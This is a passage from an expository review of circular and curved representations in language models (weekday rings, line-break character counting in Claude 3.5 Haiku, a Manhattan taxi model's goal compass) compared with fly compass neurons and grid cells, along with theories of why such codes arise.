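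Earlier work found that small changes around naturally occurring activations often have little effect, so the low sensitivity near each day suggests seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands this link. The pattern is also much weaker when the small changes point in all directions rather than along the ring, with ratios of 1.12 in Llama, 1.30 in Mistral and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL.

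Their results on time of day are easier to interpret. If the ring measured time continuously through the week, 12 hours would cover about 26 degrees. Clock times shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction away from the ring, based on the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents time of day mostly outside the weekday ring.

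The arcs might instead represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre along the line from one of the days (its "spoke"). At an even split, it lay 21% to 27% closer to the centre on average. For days two or three steps apart, the activations formed two groups, one on each day's spoke, with few in between. The spokes of adjacent days were too close together to separate cleanly.

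Results from ordinary text were similar. In 32,799 excerpts ending with a weekday, activations for the same day were widely scattered, and many seemed to lie between days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

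For weekdays, the evidence favours seven states arranged in a circle over a continuous code. This result may be specific to weekdays, since people rarely need to name anything between Monday and Tuesday. Calendar dates would be a better test because 365 points leave much smaller gaps for a fitted curve to fill. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) uses prompts with different dates to study a circle on which December lies near January.

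## Text position and travel direction in transformers

A model sometimes needs a quantity that, unlike the name of a weekday, doesn't appear in any single token, such as the number of characters already in a line or the direction of a destination. It has to work this out from many earlier tokens, much as an animal works out its position from its own movements. A language model that breaks lines of text represents the character count on a curve that doesn't close into a loop. A transformer trained on routes through Manhattan represents the direction of its destination as an angle in a plane.

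### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break such lines. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, and the current line ends with "also called" and is 42 characters long. The word "tin", with the space before it, would bring the line to 46 characters, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line would have to break first. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to combine the lengths of the tokens in the line, the width of earlier lines and the length of the word it is about to write.

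Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped a range of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model placed the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line. They then searched for the character count with a sparse dictionary similar to the autoencoders that revealed the weekday circles. Ten of its features rose and fell smoothly as the count increased; one was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two features were active at once, and those for higher counts covered wider ranges. Dictionaries of other sizes contained features with very similar ranges.

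The researchers also averaged the model's activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of the variance among them. The ten features lie along this curve, and combining them reproduces it closely, with slight kinks at the features.

Representing the count along a straight line has two drawbacks, even though a linear probe can predict the count very well (R² = 0.985). If neighbouring counts are far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the vectors for high counts become very long. Transformers also rescale their vectors before each layer uses them, which removes most differences in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and point in different directions.

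### Harmonics without a ring

The curve has ripples. The average for one count is similar to those of its neighbours, but the similarity becomes negative further away and then positive again. Fourier components describe the curve well, explaining at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of best-fitting directions.

The curve is still not a ring, because its ends do not meet. Suppose two coordinates represent the character count n as cos(2πn/300) and sin(2πn/300). From 0 to 150 characters, they trace only half a circle, so the ends lie opposite each other. Adding higher-frequency waves makes the arc ripple but cannot join its ends.

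The character count returns to zero after every line break, but it isn't cyclic like the days of the week. Sunday always comes just before Monday, while a line can end after 40 characters or after 150, so no particular count always comes just before zero.

### Detecting the end of the line

The tokens that mark line breaks carry a second count, the width of the line they end. To detect an approaching limit, the model has to compare this width with the current count. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this, which they call boundary heads. In the residual stream, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query matrix to the count and its key matrix to the width, the similarity rises to almost 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break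 when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

A single pair of waves with frequency w shows how this can work. If the head rotates the point for the count forward by wε, its match with the point for the width is

cos(wi + wε) cos wk + sin(wi + wε) sin wk = cos w(k − i − ε).

The match depends only on the number of characters remaining, k − i, and is highest when ε characters remain. If each count were a single number, a head could only shift, rescale, and then multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing as the line got longer.

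A single boundary head is too imprecise because its output is similar for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. A boundary based on three dimensions ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

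The character count comes mainly from attention in the first two layers. One first-layer head attends to the previous line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over more recent tokens. When it no longer attends to the line break at all, the line must contain about eight tokens, so the head's output indicates roughly 40 characters, adjusted for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads have different ranges. Each first-layer head's output lies nearly along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. The second layer refines the first layer's estimate.

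### Changing the count

Removing the six-dimensional count subspace from an early layer greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. In the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Making this change only in the six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the two-dimensional representation of characters remaining also changed whether it did.

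The researchers also used their explanation of the mechanism to find text that would disrupt it. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also attend to the string "@@" in lists of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted this string into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly symbols used in code. The more attention a string drew from the counting heads, the more it tended to reduce the probability of a line break.

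Together these experiments are strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the curve to break lines, although the finest interventions concern a single example.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten count features to place cells, and the features for characters remaining to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. The widening ranges also resemble human brain responses to numbers, which become less precise as the numbers grow. The researchers call these analogies imperfect. For example, place cells are individual neurons, while each feature is a direction in activation space. Because sparse dictionaries tend to divide any curve into patches, the patches alone are weak evidence of a similarity to place cells. The boundary heads are a better comparison because they compute a distance that affects the model's behaviour.

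### Other counts and other models

Todd and colleagues found a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. Three directions in layer 5 captured 96.8% of the variance among the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. In the space spanned by these directions, the averages form a helix. Removing these directions greatly increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random directions had little effect.

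Training the model to make the helix more regular, without training it on line breaks, reduced its average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. Copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. As with the months, training the shape must have changed other activity too.

The curve also seems to develop as a model learns to break lines. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to break lines at one fixed width. The curve emerged rapidly, at the same time as the model's predictions became accurate. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve formed.

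It is less clear whether models represent other ordered quantities in this way. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They trained probes to read five quantities, then counted how many directions captured 90% of the variance among each quantity's average activations. The table gives the range across the three models.

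| Quantity | Best probe score on new tokens | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Column in a table | 98% correct or better | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Row in a table | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that the finding about character counts partly generalizes, because bracket depth and table column each form a one-dimensional curve. But averages that lie mostly along one direction form a nearly straight line, unlike the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The bracket result is especially weak. In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 was an outlier while depths 2 to 10 had almost identical directions, and a single outlier can produce one dominant direction without an ordered curve. The bracket probes also scored at least 99% on their training tokens,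 so they had mostly learned details that did not carry over to new tokens.

They also scored how much each attention head rearranges the averages, using 1 minus the correlation between the distances separating the averages before and after applying the head's query matrix. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B but 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. The highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-4B kept the indentation levels in order but scrambled the orders of magnitude. The score does not show whether a head compares two counts, as a boundary head does.

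Finally, they replaced the activity along three directions with activity from a token with a different value. For indentation, this reduced the probes' accuracy by 49 to 67 percentage points, while changing three random directions had almost no effect. The researchers note that this shows where the readable information lies but doesn't show whether the models use it.

### Tracking position in Manhattan

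In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride started with tokens for the origin and destination, followed by moves such as N or SW, and the models learned to predict the next move. The most accurate model, trained on random walks, made legal moves 99% of the time. But the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its outputs contained many impossible streets, and they concluded that the model had not learned the real map.

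Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the same model's activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection its own direction in activation space. At layer 18, choosing the nearest average identified the taxi's current intersection 99.7% of the time. The model also uses these directions to choose moves. When a taxi was one move from its destination, the researchers subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the one for another intersection that was also one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the correct move from the new intersection in more than half of the trials.

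Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets mainly to interference. More than 4,500 intersections share about 244 dimensions, so when the signal for the true intersection is weak, a wrong one can affect the next move. When they added the correct direction back after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The model could find its position by combining the origin with every move so far, or by using its earlier position estimates. To test which it does, the researchers removed position information from what attention reads at earlier tokens and left the latest token unchanged. The table shows the results for rides of 27 to 34 moves.

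| Earlier positions left in place | Current intersection identified |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| Last 20 | 99.2% |
| Last 6 | 91.7% |
| Last 1 | 60.0% |
| None | 14.8% |

Removing information about the earlier moves instead left accuracy at 99.0%. On long rides, the model therefore combines the latest move with several recent estimates of its position. Beckmann and colleagues call this reliance on recent estimates a look-back window. On rides of only two to four moves, the model identified 69.2% of intersections without any earlier positions, so it can partly compute its position from the origin.

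### The goal compass

Knowing which moves are legal does not tell the model which one leads towards its destination. An exploratory search with a sparse autoencoder revealed features that responded to the destination's bearing, the compass direction from the current intersection to the destination. Beckmann and colleagues then constructed what they call a goal compass:

1. They subtracted each intersection's average activation, to reduce the influence of the taxi's location.
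2. They sorted the remaining activity into 16 bins by bearing, each covering 22.5 degrees, and found the average μ_b for each bin b.
3. They combined the averages into two axes, where θ_b is the bearing at the centre of bin b:
   v_cos = Σ_b cos θ_b μ_b and v_sin = Σ_b sin θ_b μ_b.
4. They scaled both axes to length 1 and measured the activation's coordinates along them. The angle of the resulting point is the decoded bearing.

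The median error at layer 16 was 18.1 degrees on rides not used to build the axes. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees.

Part of this result follows from how the axes were constructed. The cosine and sine weights keep only the first Fourier component of the 16 averages, so they produce a plane with an angle in it for almost any code that varies with bearing. If the model had only four separate states, for north, east, south and west, each covering 90 degrees, the axes would still place them at four points around a circle. The median error without noise would be 22.5 degrees, not much worse than the actual result. The decoding error therefore shows that the plane contains information about bearing, but not that the model's activity forms a continuous ring.

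The interventions are better evidence because they test how the model uses the plane. The researchers replaced the compass component at layer 15 with one for a chosen bearing at every move and let the model choose up to 12 legal moves. Over 16 chosen bearings, the taxi's overall direction of travel had a median error that was, by coincidence, also 18.1 degrees. The streets were not the main source of this error, because the best possible 12-move routes had a median error of only 1 degree. The result still doesn't establish a continuous ring, since a model with four states could travel northeast by mixing moves north and east.

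Removing the plane at layer 18 made the model much worse at reaching its destination, especially a distant one.

| Shortest distance to destination | Rides reaching it, compass intact | Rides reaching it, compass removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% |
| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% |
| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% |

At least 99.5% of moves remained legal in every group, and removing a random plane had almost no effect on how often the taxi arrived. The goal compass and the representation of the current intersection therefore have different functions. The intersection's direction raises the scores of legal moves, and the compass raises the scores of moves towards the destination.

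A transformer can also represent the direction to its goal without having a good map. Two models trained on shortest or nearly shortest paths could be steered with median errors of 25.8 and 23.2 degrees, but researchers could reliably identify the current position in these models at fewer than a fifth of the intersections.

### Goal directions in the fly

The fly's heading bump represents the direction the fly is facing. A second bump of activity, in the FC2 neurons of the nearby fan-shaped body, is a better match for the goal compass. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded both bumps in tethered flies. The flies often kept walking at a constant angle to a bright bar on a screen, as insects do with the sun.

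When the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, the heading bump followed it, but on average the FC2 bump stayed where it was. They analysed only trials in which the fly then turned back to its earlier direction, because its goal had presumably not changed in those trials.

The researchers also used light to create an FC2 bump at either of two places. The flies turned and walked in directions that differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the 173 degrees expected from the distance between the two places. Like the results of steering the goal compass, this is evidence that changing the represented direction changes the direction of travel.

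A fly's goal can also be the edge of an odour band, rather than a fixed direction or a known location. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) let flies follow a virtual band of odour. When a fly was outside the band, its FC2 neurons signalled the direction back to the edge. When the researchers removed the odour, flies kept walking in the direction that had led back to it, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres. They seemed to remember the direction of the edge but not its distance.

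To act on a goal direction, the fly has to convert it into a left or right turn. PFL3 neurons receive both the heading signal and the goal signal, and each projects to either the left or the right side of the brain. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the firing rate of one such neuron as

f(cos(H − h) + d cos(G − g)),

where H is the heading, G is the goal direction, h and g are the neuron's preferred values for each, and d is the relative strength of the goal signal. Each neuron's preferred heading differs from its preferred goal by an angle s. The difference is anticlockwise for neurons that project to the right and clockwise for those that project to the left.

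The researchers took the function f from recordings, but squaring shows how the circuit works. With angles measured clockwise and preferred goals evenly spaced around the circle, the average rate on the right minus the average rate on the left is

d cos(G − H − s) − d cos(G − H + s) = 2d sin s sin(G − H).

This signal is positive when the goal lies to the right, negative when it lies to the left, and zero when the fly faces its goal. If f were linear, the cosines would cancel around the circle and leave no turning signal. The value of s affects the signal's strength but not the direction the fly settles on. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* suggests an s of about 90 degrees, while the activity that Mussells Pires and colleagues recorded on each side peaked about 70 degrees from the goal.

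Experiments support this model. A difference in activity between the two sides preceded a turn by about 100 milliseconds, and stimulating PFL3 neurons on one side usually made the fly turn to that side. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) describes a third population, PFL2, which also links the heading signal to movement. The left PFL3, right PFL3 and PFL2 neurons each receive a copy of the heading signal, and the three copies are shifted by about 120 degrees from one another.

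The table compares what each system represents.

| System | What it represents | Frame of reference | Effect on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly's compass neurons | Current heading | The surroundings | Supplies the heading to PFL3 neurons |
| Fly's FC2 neurons | Direction the fly is trying to go | The surroundings | Supplies the goal to PFL3 neurons |
| Fly's PFL3 neurons | Whether the goal lies to the left or right | The fly's body | Turns the fly |
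| Manhattan model's goal compass | Direction from the current intersection to the destination | The map | Raises the scores of moves in that direction |

The Manhattan model has no counterpart to the conversion in PFL3 neurons. It doesn't need one because its moves are already compass directions, so it can go north whichever way the taxi is facing. Its compass also has to change as the taxi moves, because the direction to a fixed destination depends on the current intersection. By contrast, a fly holding a constant angle to the sun can keep the same goal direction wherever it goes.

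## Whether shared pressures produce the circles

Four pressures could explain why circular and periodic codes appear in systems as different as a fly's brain and a language model. The table shows what each predicts and what would count against it. Several of these pressures may act on the same system.

| Pressure | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry in the data | Circles form wherever the statistics of a set of items depend only on the distance between them, even if the system never calculates with the items | A circle for items whose statistics lack this symmetry |
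| The need to add angles | Circles form where a system has to shift a cyclic variable by varying amounts | A circle that plays no part when the system makes such shifts |
| Resistance to noise | The mixture of Fourier components suits the noise in the system | Components that admit avoidable noise |
| Biological costs | Single cells have bumps rather than waves, and cells with similar tuning lie close together | The same tuning in systems without these costs |

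### Circles from word statistics

Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months for word embeddings, the fixed vectors that methods such as word2vec learn only from how often words occur near one another. For words i and j, the quantity that matters is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)],

where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency of the pair. M is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training brings the dot product of two words' vectors close to Mᵢⱼ. The main directions of variation among the vectors are then the eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

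Now suppose that M for two months depends only on the interval between them. The 12 × 12 table of months is circulant, so its eigenvectors are Fourier components, and a month at angle θ on the calendar has the vector

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, …).

The amplitudes depend on how quickly M falls as the interval grows. In Wikipedia, an exponential curve fits the months well. Let the year run from −1 to 1 with its ends joined, and let M fall as exp(−|x|/σ), summed over this year's months and those of earlier and later years. With many evenly spaced items, the eigenvalue for component n is proportional to

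∫ exp(−|x|/σ) cos(πnx) dx = 2σ/(1 + π²σ²n²),

and aₙ is the square root of this. For σ = 1, which is half a year, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15, a ratio of 1 : 0.52 : 0.35. With only 12 items, the same curve gives 1 : 0.54 : 0.38.

The largest component arranges the months in a circle in two dimensions. In three dimensions, the second component bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted closed curve. The theory predicts the components' relative sizes better than their absolute sizes, partly because its simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has many.

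Unlike the other months, "May" lies off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that it was a month. The theory of fixed vectors does not cover this use of context.

### Scales with ends

Historical years do not wrap around, so M is no longer circulant, although it can still depend only on the interval between two years. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for the exponential curve. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they don't complete whole cycles. For σ = 1, the first three complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the first year and the last. The first and third have opposite values at the two ends, which keeps the curve open. The faster waves add ripples like those in the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

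The years from 1700 to 2020 form such a curve in the Wikipedia embeddings, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that their statistics differ from those of other years. The kinks support the theory because they occur where the symmetry in the text is weakest.

### A circle without pairs of months

The months form a circle even without direct evidence about which months occur together. In the matrix M for 25,000 words, Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months to zero, which removes what a model could learn from sentences that mention two months. With vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

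The other words in the vocabulary make this possible. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each seasonal word i is most common at time tᵢ of the year, and that its frequency at time t is Pᵢ[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]. Averaged over the year, the frequency of a pair is

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. If the seasons are evenly spread, the table for all N seasonal words is circulant, and its largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. The pairs of months fill only 144 entries of this table, so changing them hardly affects its main eigenvectors.

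The circle also depends on the vectors having fewer dimensions than there are words, so that they keep only the strongest patterns in M, including the seasons. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce every entry of M, including the zeros, and the circle would disappear. Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation by building embeddings from the 12 months and a few other words. Adding ten strongly seasonal words restored the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

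### Chords and stars

In October 2026, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extended the theory from shifts around a circle to any group, which is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. If applying the same transformation to both words leaves M unchanged, the embeddings' coordinates are entries of the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest blocks of matrices that combine the way the transformations do. For shifts around a circle, they are rotation matrices with entries cos kθ and sin kθ, so the months are a special case.

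The study's new test case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Music theorists have long treated chords as symmetric under transposition, which moves every note by the same amount, and inversion, which turns the intervals upside down. The study replaced each entry of M with the average over all pairs of chords that these operations make equivalent. The averages depend on only 19 numbers, compared with 300 in the full table, but capture 82% of its variation. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.98.

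The evidence is more mixed for the night sky. Earlier work had found that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. The theory predicts this sphere along with finer waves across its surface, and five of the seven models examined had both in the expected order. But in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, objects close together in the sky did not tend to appear together in text. The researchers found that tendency only in four astronomy books, which they had picked from 24 by testing for it. A large model was probably trained on many more such books, but the study did not examine any model's training text.

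### The need to add angles

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, start from what an animal does with a code rather than from the statistics of its surroundings. They require that a turn through an angle α changes the activity g in the same way whatever the current heading is:

g(θ + α) = T(α) g(θ),

where T(α) is a matrix. A turn through α followed by one through β must have the same effect as a single turn through α + β, so T(β)T(α) = T(α + β), and a full turn must change nothing. For two neurons, the only solutions, apart from a change of axes, are rotations through nα, where n is a whole number. The code is then (cos nθ, sin nθ). A larger population can combine several frequencies, but each one uses two dimensions, so N neurons have room for fewer than N/2.

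The result depends on requiring a matrix to carry out each turn. A brain could update its activity in a less regular way, and Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge that a separate matrix for every movement is not very biologically plausible.

Small transformers trained on modular addition provide the clearest evidence that the need to add angles can produce circles by itself. In the full table of sums modulo 113, each number a occurs exactly once with each number b and exactly once with each answer c. All pairs are therefore equally common, so M is zero throughout and the theory of word statistics predicts no circle. The only regularity is in the triples (a, b, c), and the network has to learn it to get the sums right. The rotation T(α) is the trigonometric identity that these networks use to add.

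Two theories describe how training produces the circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) studies addition modulo 97. The output weights shrink to a plane, although classifiers often learn to place their classes as far apart as possible, which would take 96 dimensions for 97 answers. The corrections to the embeddings then lie in the same plane, while weight decay or a similar effect removes everything outside it. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) finds that networks begin to generalize when they come to respect the symmetry of their task, and that weight decay then favours a compact shape, which in its experiments is a closed helix. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) connects Fourier features more generally to networks whose output stays the same under a group of transformations.

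Llama-3.1-8B is a counterexample, because it represents months in a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues also found that it cannot do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. Word embeddings are an even clearer case, because they contain the circle but perform no calculation. For months, symmetry in the text is therefore the better explanation. Both pressures seem to act on numbers, because altering the text weakens the code for the last digit, and training on addition alone can produce that code.

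### Why grid cells repeat

All the grid cells in a module respond identically at places one lattice step apart, so their regular lattices would be a poor choice if the cells only encoded position. Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes under different requirements, with few neurons and limited, non-negative activity.

| How the theory scores the code | Without path integration | With path integration |
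|---|---|---|
| Separating two places further always helps | Place cells | One grid module |
| Separating two places helps only until they are distinct | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

They conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code for path integration, but not for position. This holds only when neurons are scarce. When there are more neurons than places to distinguish, place cells are the most efficient in all four cases.

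Symmetry in the data explains grid cells less well. The statistics of an animal's movement can explain why waves appear, but not why thousands of cells share one lattice. Karkada and colleagues suggest that learning to predict an animal's next position would also produce Fourier components. An older theory of this kind treats grid cells as eigenvectors of a matrix that records how often the animal moves from one place to another. Dorrell and Whittington object that the resulting modules contain only two cells each, that many of these cells have stripes or blobs instead of hexagonal lattices, and that the patterns depend much more on how the animal moves than those of real grid cells do.

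Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Principle of Isomorphism* that a task constrains the overall shape of a code more than it constrains the tuning of single cells. Movements across a floor can be added in any order with the same result. If the code has to reproduce this addition, and its states form a connected, bounded surface without edges, a theorem about groups implies that the surface must be a torus. The same argument gives a circle for head direction. Xu and colleagues also derive the torus from the requirement that distances within the code match those on a flat floor.

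Much of this assumes that the code has no edges. Head direction has none, but a room does, and a flat sheet of activity could also represent a room. Xu and colleagues also built a network whose states had to form a torus. It developed hexagonal firing patterns only when the torus was of intermediate size, so the toroidal shape alone does not explain these patterns.

### Non-negative firing and other costs

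A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so a cell tuned to cos θ needs a constant added to it. The constant uses energy but carries no information about the angle. Dorrell and colleagues point out that adding higher frequencies can reduce it. For example:

| Tuning curve | Constant needed | Share of mean squared activity that varies with angle |
|---|---|---|
| cos θ | 1 | 33% |
| cos θ + ½ cos 2θ | 0.75 | 53% |

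The second curve also has a narrower peak, so the same limit on activity favours a bump over a plain wave. All the cells can share these two frequencies if their tuning curves are shifted copies of one another, as in a standard ring attractor.

*Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks* (Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2018) derives bumps in a different way. Its networks are optimized to preserve the similarities between inputs using neurons whose activity cannot be negative, and each neuron ends up responding to a small patch of the inputs. For inputs on a circle, *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) shows that the exact tuning curve is a cosine cut off at zero.

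Unlike firing rates, the values in a transformer's residual stream can be negative, yet the features that sparse autoencoders find there resemble bumps. Most of these autoencoders allow only non-negative activity and penalize its total, much the same constraints that these theories place on neurons.

However, non-negative firing doesn't always produce a single bump. Fast-spiking cells in the mouse postsubiculum often have two or three peaks, which random connections can explain. The evidence that short wiring matters is also mixed. If it did, cells with similar preferred angles should be close together. They are in the fly, but researchers have not found this arrangement in rodents.

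### Noise that accumulates and noise that does not

Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues favour a single Fourier component for a compass that has to hold its heading over time, since extra components let through more noise. Many other patterns of activity add vectors as easily as waves do, so they reject an older explanation that the fly's activity is wave-like because waves make vector addition easy.

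Extra components can also drift relative to the first. Suppose a code uses the first and second components equally, and the second slips by half a cycle while the first stays correct. The activity then matches two headings equally well, about 76 degrees on either side of the true one.

A transformer that computes a sum reads the result soon afterwards, so errors have less time to accumulate, and higher frequencies help to separate neighbouring answers. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons in layer 18 of Llama that track whether a sum is odd or even, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. Grid modules also combine several frequencies. Dorrell and colleagues predict that these frequencies should not be in simple ratios such as 3 to 2, because such waves often repeat together, and the places where they do are hard to tell apart.

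Noise resistance can explain both a single frequency component in the fly, if its wiring does follow one cosine, and several in other systems. Because it fits both cases, it explains the mixture of frequencies within circles better than it explains why the circles exist. Margin maximization plays a similar role in small transformers.

### One calculation, two kinds of matrix

The algebra of circulant matrices applies to both word statistics and ring wiring. An eigenvalue sets the size of a component in a table of word statistics, but in a ring of neurons it determines whether the component persists.

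For the exponential curve with σ = 1, the second and third eigenvalues are 0.27 and 0.12 times the first. Word embeddings keep all three components, with amplitudes of 1, 0.52 and 0.35, so their fixed vectors form a bent loop. A simple ring of neurons can use the same matrix for its connections, scaled so that the first eigenvalue is 1, with uniform inhibition to suppress the constant component. Only the first component then persists, as a single wave that can rest at any angle. The second shrinks at a rate of 0.73 per time constant and falls below 3% of its initial size within five time constants.

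Learning can turn one kind of matrix into the other. In the rule that Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues propose for the fly, the connection between neurons n and m settles at the average product of their activities, divided by the average square of one neuron's activity. If the activities are cosines and the fly faces every direction equally, this is

average of cos(θ − φₙ) cos(θ − φₘ) ÷ average of cos²(θ − φₙ) = cos(φₙ − φₘ).

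The learning rule turns regularities in the activity into regularities in the wiring. If real flies learn this way, symmetry in the data helps build their compass too, although nobody has observed this rule operating in flies.

Shared mathematics therefore explains why Fourier components appear in both text models and brains. It also explains the closed loop, since any smooth code for an angle needs one. Showing that the codes also have a common function would require evidence that both systems use them for the same purpose.

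| System | Where the symmetry lies | Whether the system adds with the circular code |
|---|---|---|
| Fly's compass | Connections between neurons | Yes, whenever the fly turns |
| Small transformers trained on modular addition | The task | Yes, for each sum |
| Numbers in language models | Text and decimal notation | Yes, in the models tested |
| Months in Llama-3.1-8B | Text | No, it uses its code for numbers |
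| Months in word embeddings | Text | No, the vectors are fixed |

The fly's compass and the small transformers are the closest match in function, since both combine an angle with a second quantity to get a new angle. The circle of months is the most familiar one in language models, but it has the least in common with a compass.

### Experiments that could separate the pressures

Researchers could train a language model on twelve invented words to separate the effect of symmetry in text from that of the need to add. The words would occur together in the text according to one circular order, while questions about adding them would follow an unrelated order. A circle in the first order would come from the text, and a circle in the second from the arithmetic. Removing each circle in turn would show which one the model uses to answer the questions. Researchers would also need to control the rest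 of the vocabulary, because the experiments with seasonal words show that a few related words can restore a circle.

Raising mice so that they face some directions much more often than others could test whether the statistics of experience shape the ring. If they do, the ring should be distorted, just as the world wars distort the curve of years. Accurate path integration, by contrast, requires equal spacing regardless of the animal's experience. The same test in flies could show whether they learn the compass wiring, since the proposed learning rule produces a regular ring only if the fly faces all directions equally often.

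Researchers could vary the other pressures one at a time in artificial recurrent networks. In networks trained to hold an angle in memory, more noise should reduce the number of Fourier components, and allowing negative activity should remove the preference for bumps without breaking the loop. Given the dispute over trained grid cells, such a study would have to test many networks and several kinds of output before attributing a result to any one pressure.

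## How brains and transformers hold, update and restore an angle

A fly's compass circuit and a transformer can both represent an angle, but the fly's circuit holds it only as neural activity that it must continuously sustain. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token, so it can look up the information the angle was calculated from and recalculate the angle.

### Three kinds of time in a transformer

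Three processes in a transformer could correspond to time in a brain: activity passing through the layers, tokens following one another in the text, and repeated passes generating new text.

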